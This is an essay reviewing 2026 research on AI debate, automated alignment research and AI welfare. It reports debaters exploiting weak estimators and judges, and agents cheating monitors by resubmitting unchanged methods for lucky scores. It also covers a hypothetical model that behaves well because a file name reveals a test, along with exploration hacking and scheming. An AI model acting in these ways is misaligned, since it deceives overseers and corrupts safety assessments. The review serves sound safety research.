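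In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on a prover-estimator game. The agents consistently failed to learn truthful reasoning, and either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. This counts against the claim that training can find the honest strategy, even if theory shows that one exists. But the result may not carry over to the game considered in the safety case, where the estimator is one of the two players, because Guan and Hou describe an estimator that evaluates competing provers.

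### Selecting answers instead of training

Arcadia Alignment ran the other study on Pfau's list, and Pfau co-wrote it with Gould, Martin, Aristizabal and Marshall. The study replaced training with best-of-N, which means drawing N outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. Weaker models acted as judges.

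Suppose the judge has ranked the 50 solutions, and the proposer draws ten of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest-ranked. Each draw misses the top solution with probability 49/50, so the proposer keeps the top solution with probability 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single draw. The proposer keeps the second-best solution if it draws that one but never the top one, which has probability (49/50)¹⁰ − (48/50)¹⁰, or about 15%. Selecting this way raises accuracy if the judge ranks correct solutions highly and lowers it if the judge is easy to fool. The critic selects in the same way, but keeps the critique that lowers the judge's score the most.

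The researchers used 28 questions from three domains: programming, visual grid puzzles, and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Without a critic, stronger selection won more approval from the judge on programming questions but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming and Lean questions. Selecting the harshest critiques brought no significant further gain in any domain. A rebuttal round helped on programming and the puzzles but hurt on Lean, where the proposer did better when given more room to think instead.

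One of the programming examples suggests that a critique can persuade the judge without being right in its details. The proposer had given a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique included a calculation for a tree with one point on either side of the starting point. Its answer was 6 steps, which matched the formula, and the judge's score for the solution stayed at 59%. A strong critique gave an answer of 4 for the same tree, and the score fell to zero. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but the correct figure is 5: one step to the first point, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other point.

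In a follow-up comment, Pfau distinguished two ways extra critiques might help. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques makes the estimate steadier, while picking the harshest critique puts more pressure on the proposer. He found that averaging had a large effect and that harshness had very little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal round. Averaging also beat simple majority voting by about 20 percentage points, which surprised him. If this holds more widely, much of debate's benefit may come from having several opinions, and less from the contest that is supposed to reward honesty.

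In preliminary runs at DeepMind, however, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. Both findings could be right, because best-of-N can only choose among outputs the model already produces, whereas a proposer in a long training run has time to learn how to beat a critic that never changes.

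In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also tested debate without training. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in five of eight combinations of models and tasks, mainly when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Rebuttals added little. The judges may have trusted the critic too much. One judge gave the right verdict 87.5% of the time when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic agree with the proposer, and the debate researcher Julian Michael commented that this was closer to a grading aid than to adversarial debate. He also worried that their scoring measure favoured debate, but the gains in the five combinations remained when they used another measure.

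### Human judges

The safety case needs human judges without large systematic errors, and a model that simulates them accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would have scored about 50%. Hearing from only one side brought no improvement. Groups whose members cast weighted votes reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate may therefore help people without helping the models used to simulate them.

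*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges by having 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to information given early on. These tactics moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge. The effects might also cancel out if both debaters learned the same tactics. Still, the study shows the kind of systematic error that training could exploit.

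### Claims without a direct test

The experiments mainly address whether debaters can learn to play well and whether good play leads to correct answers. The studies by Wells and colleagues, Arcadia and DeepMind all used short debates about a whole solution, so they do not show whether splitting an answer into smaller claims works or whether obfuscated arguments would appear. None followed a system through deployment with continued training or counted how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a research project.

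Exploration hacking is also untested, though one DeepMind experiment came close to testing it. The researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, but training with a critic overrode the instruction and brought accuracy back to about its usual peak. They described this as a relatively mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

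## Arguments about automated research and AI welfare

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, all then at AISI, argued that alignment research done largely by AI systems could go disastrously wrong even if no AI system attempts sabotage.

### How a safety assessment could mislead

They criticise a leading plan for aligning superintelligence. One generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe, the next does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time. Every round ends with an estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The argument that this estimate could be confidently wrong has four premises:

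1. Making the estimate takes judgements that have no clear standard of correctness and that people systematically get wrong, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about behaviour elsewhere.
2. Agents that learn from human approval will make errors in these judgements, and human reviewers will miss many of them.
3. Such errors are harder to spot in AI research than in human research.
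4. Alignment researchers cannot count on finding the errors later, because the first sign of one might be a dangerous system already in use.

It follows that agents have to make these judgements well the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to.

The fourth premise matters most, since human science is full of bad judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and eventually abandoned the idea because of experiments. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so for now alignment researchers can learn from their mistakes. The premise applies only once a system is capable enough for a single mistake to be catastrophic.

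Several reasons support the third premise. Training agents on reviewers' approval removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes no person would, produce papers faster than people can read them, and may come to rely on arguments people cannot follow. Agents that share weights and training data also tend to be wrong about the same things.

Shared errors can ruin an estimate even when each paper is sound on its own. As an illustration, suppose ten papers each find evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all rely on one theory of how such agents behave. If the chance of scheming was 50% beforehand and each paper halves the odds, ten independent papers would lower the chance to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%, or roughly fifty times higher.

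### Pfau's exchange with an optimist

Pfau made a version of this argument on his own, in a comment on *Alignment is not solved* (2026), a post by Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Leike argued that people do not have to align a superintelligence themselves, only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it. He argued that they could still read and understand such a model's work, and that progress in many areas is already measurable.

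Pfau answered that three features of automated research are a bigger problem than the average quality of a model's judgement. First, science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and a field that relies on one model, or a few similar ones, loses that check. Second, judgement calls occur throughout research, so nobody can check them separately. Third, a model's judgement currently rests on human examples. For instance, people who write proofs also explain them, so a model can learn what a good explanation looks like. As models go beyond what people can do, fewer such examples exist, and training depends more on which outputs people happen to prefer.

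Red teaming, or trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, shows how the first two might work. Suppose an agent has to find out whether a new model would scheme. It decides which behaviours to look for, builds a simulated workplace, interprets the transcripts and chooses what to report. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that it names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. The model behaves well, and the agent truthfully reports that it found no scheming. A reviewer who reruns the code will get the same result. If copies of the agent run nine more studies, they may well repeat the mistake.

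Leike suggested having models replicate the most interesting results many times, but replications by the same kind of model would not catch this error. He also said that decisions requiring research taste take up very little of his team's time. That is weak reassurance, because a decision made in a minute can invalidate a month of experiments. His reply to the third worry is better. He argued that if a human-level researcher is enough, people need not supervise anything far more capable than themselves before handing over. But he conceded that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks of this kind, despite spending a good part of 2025 on them.

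Others think people will cope better than Pfau expects. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argued that much alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. Under the forum summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter predicted that readers would discount AI-written work, treating millions of papers as if they were thousands. The main harm would then be lost productivity rather than false confidence. This is plausible for mistakes people know to expect, but the right discount is harder to judge for mistakes nobody has found yet, and a company with a model ready to release has a reason to set it low.

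### Research that a computer can score

In March 2025, Pfau was more hopeful about at least one field, interpretability. He argued in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* that AI systems could take over interpretability research because a computer could check their progress. One agent would develop a method for analysing a network, and a second would use the analysis on tasks the first had never seen, such as estimating how well the network could perform with the best possible prompt. The method would score well if it gave better answers than studying the network's behaviour alone, or the same answers with less computation. Pfau thought that about 25 such tasks would be enough, and gave a 66% chance that the field would become fully automated between 2027 and 2030.

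He did not extend this to topics such as power-seeking or corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it). Much of the research on these topics is working out what to measure, so nobody can define a score in advance. He also doubted that the resulting methods would reveal a model scheming towards a very long-term goal.

In 2025, Pfau saw this difficulty in some research topics but not others. By 2026, he saw it in every long task, including writing code. His interpretability scheme still partly works under the later view, because an agent that makes bad judgement calls should produce a method that scores badly on the unseen tasks.

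The best evidence for automation so far also comes from research whose results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to fix one failure at a time in a small model. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method counted as a failure if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

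Anthropic reports that the agents reduced all ten failures they worked on, closing between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For example, a model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

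On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%. The comparison overstates the agents' advantage, since the 28 researchers in the study each had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead is luck. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own.

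The study does not refute Bowkis and colleagues, whose paper it cites. Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than human opinion, to test whether a fix worked. People still chose and validated the benchmarks, which mattered because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised only one. The approach could not be used on failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

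Some of the results support Pfau's worry about similar models, since several agents working in parallel did not provide several independent opinions. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95% used the same family of techniques. Human researchers also tend to favor whatever methods are popular, and the agents switched methods on two other failures when something else worked better.

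The monitors also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. None of the cheating affected the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment came closer to the plan of having each generation align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The training data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of automated audit used for the final score. In the main experiments the audit was a separate test, so this result is weaker evidence that the model really improved.

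Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The estimate for another human researcher was 77%. The gap may close soon, since the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points and Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that addressed different research questions. But agreement among the researchers was just 53% before they discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest cases, so a model could match these preferences perfectly and still be wrong about which research matters.

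### Why Resolution is betting on automation

Less than a month after the paper appeared on the forum, Pfau and Irving helped launch Resolution, which plans to automate as much as it can. The founders cited the paper in their launch post and said they were not confident that automation would work in time. They thought it had become feasible, however, because coding agents had been improving rapidly since late 2025 and AI systems were producing new mathematics, including a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

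The founders plan to catch hidden errors by combining theory with experiment. If an agent's idea does well in experiments, trying to prove that it works may expose a flaw. If the agent has a proof, an experiment may show that its assumptions do not fit real networks. Each check has a fair chance of catching a mistake that the other misses. The founders also plan to have models from different families check one another's work, which should reduce shared errors, and to rely on experienced researchers to choose directions.

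A computer can check a proof without any research taste, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem is about the right thing, for example whether its definition of honesty captures what people care about. The founders acknowledge this and say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Theory could still help a great deal if it replaced hundreds of small judgement calls with a few definitions and assumptions that people had time to examine. It is an open question whether alignment can be reduced to so few.

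### Motives and the speed of self-improvement

Saying that a model is scheming is a claim about its motives, but two models with different motives can behave identically in almost every test. In the CoinRun experiment, running right and fetching the coin had the same result during training, so the agent's behaviour did not show which goal it had learned. *From personas to intentions* (2026), a post on Pfau's list, proposes a research programme for telling such cases apart. It builds on the persona selection model. According to this theory, as Anthropic explains it, a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them.

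The post then discusses what motivates that character, distinguishing between drives (stable tendencies to act in certain ways), values (standards of good and bad) and priorities (which settle conflicts between them). To identify these, researchers would also have to examine the model's internal workings and create situations in which rival explanations predict different actions, because watching ordinary behaviour is not enough.

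One concrete proposal is "inverse constitution learning". AI companies train models using constitutions, documents that set out the values and priorities they want a model to have. Researchers would work backwards to reconstruct the constitution a model actually follows. They might find, for example, that avoiding harm overrides being helpful, and then predict when a model will stop helping. The post reports no experiments. One commenter warned that maps of a model's motives could quickly become too messy to use, and preferred to investigate one suspicious act at a time.

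The plan to have each generation of AI align the next also depends on how fast capabilities grow, because an agent may not be able to assess a successor far more capable than itself. In a forum comment, *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, Pfau argued against two of his former reasons for expecting a sudden jump in capabilities.

The first was that an AI able to modify itself would improve much faster. Pfau replied that it would still have to search through an enormous number of possible changes and work out which had helped, just as people given perfect tools for brain surgery would not know which neurons to alter. The second was that an AI could train on the problems that most increase general ability. He thought these would be hard to find, and doubted that any would be far better than the ones people already use. Long-term planning, for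 instance, is hard to practise because few situations give quick feedback on it.

These arguments make a jump from self-knowledge less likely, but Pfau noted that they do not cover faster progress from automated researchers, which is the more immediate possibility. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses that feedback loop mathematically. It finds that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. Growth could become infinite only if the time each cycle of the loop takes shrank rapidly towards zero. Neither the earlier arguments nor this paper rules out progress too fast for alignment research to keep up.

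### AI welfare

Pfau defended "empirical expressivism", a view that traces moral language to emotional reactions, in two early essays on metaethics, one of them also posted as *My meta ethics and possible implications for EA*. According to his CV, his joint report for Anthropic was on "Responsible Scaling for AI Moral Patienthood", and the work assessed what the philosophical literature implies for language models. It is unclear whether that work contributed to the paper on AI welfare he co-wrote.

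*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argued that some AI systems might realistically be moral patients by about 2035, meaning that they matter for their own sake. Robert Long and Jeff Sebo led the work, and Pfau was one of six other main authors. The paper does not claim that any AI system is a moral patient or that one definitely will be.

They describe two routes to that status, through consciousness and through robust agency. Consciousness here means having subjective experience. Robust agency means setting and pursuing goals through certain kinds of planning, reasoning and choice of action. Each route depends on three claims:

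- Having the capacity is enough to make something a moral patient.
- Certain kinds of computation are enough to produce the capacity.
- Some AI systems will perform those computations in the near future.

One feature that might be enough to make an AI system conscious is a global workspace, a central store that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. Some theories hold that this is what makes a brain conscious, and engineers could build one into an AI system, perhaps without meaning to. Whether it would make the system conscious is among the hardest questions in science and philosophy. The claim that conscious beings matter morally is widely accepted for beings that can feel pleasure or pain, but more controversial for beings whose experiences are never good or bad.

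All three claims have to be true together, which makes a route less likely than any one of its steps. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the route would have a chance of just under 3%. The second route raises the total somewhat. Long and colleagues need only a chance large enough to justify cheap precautions, and they recommend three for AI companies:

- Acknowledge that AI welfare is a serious and difficult issue, and make sure that language models' answers reflect this.
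- Assess systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency, adapting the methods researchers use for animals.
- Prepare policies for treating systems with appropriate moral concern, drawing on expert and public opinion.

A serious objection is that such caution could do great harm. People who mistake machines for moral patients may divert money and care from humans and animals who need them. They might also grant AI systems legal and political rights that the systems could use against human interests. The mistake is easy to make because companies often design chatbots to seem conscious and charming.

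Long and colleagues take this danger seriously, but argue that treating every AI system as an object is risky too. People were slow to accept evidence that animals suffer, partly because industries depended on ignoring it. Companies could also run far more copies of an AI system than there are animals on farms. Long and colleagues argue that because either mistake could be grave, companies should find out more before deciding how to treat these systems.

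This is a good defence of assessing systems and preparing policies, neither of which commits anyone to granting rights. It works less well for the first recommendation, because even if a chatbot is right to tell millions of users that its moral status is an open question, some of them may conclude that it is conscious.
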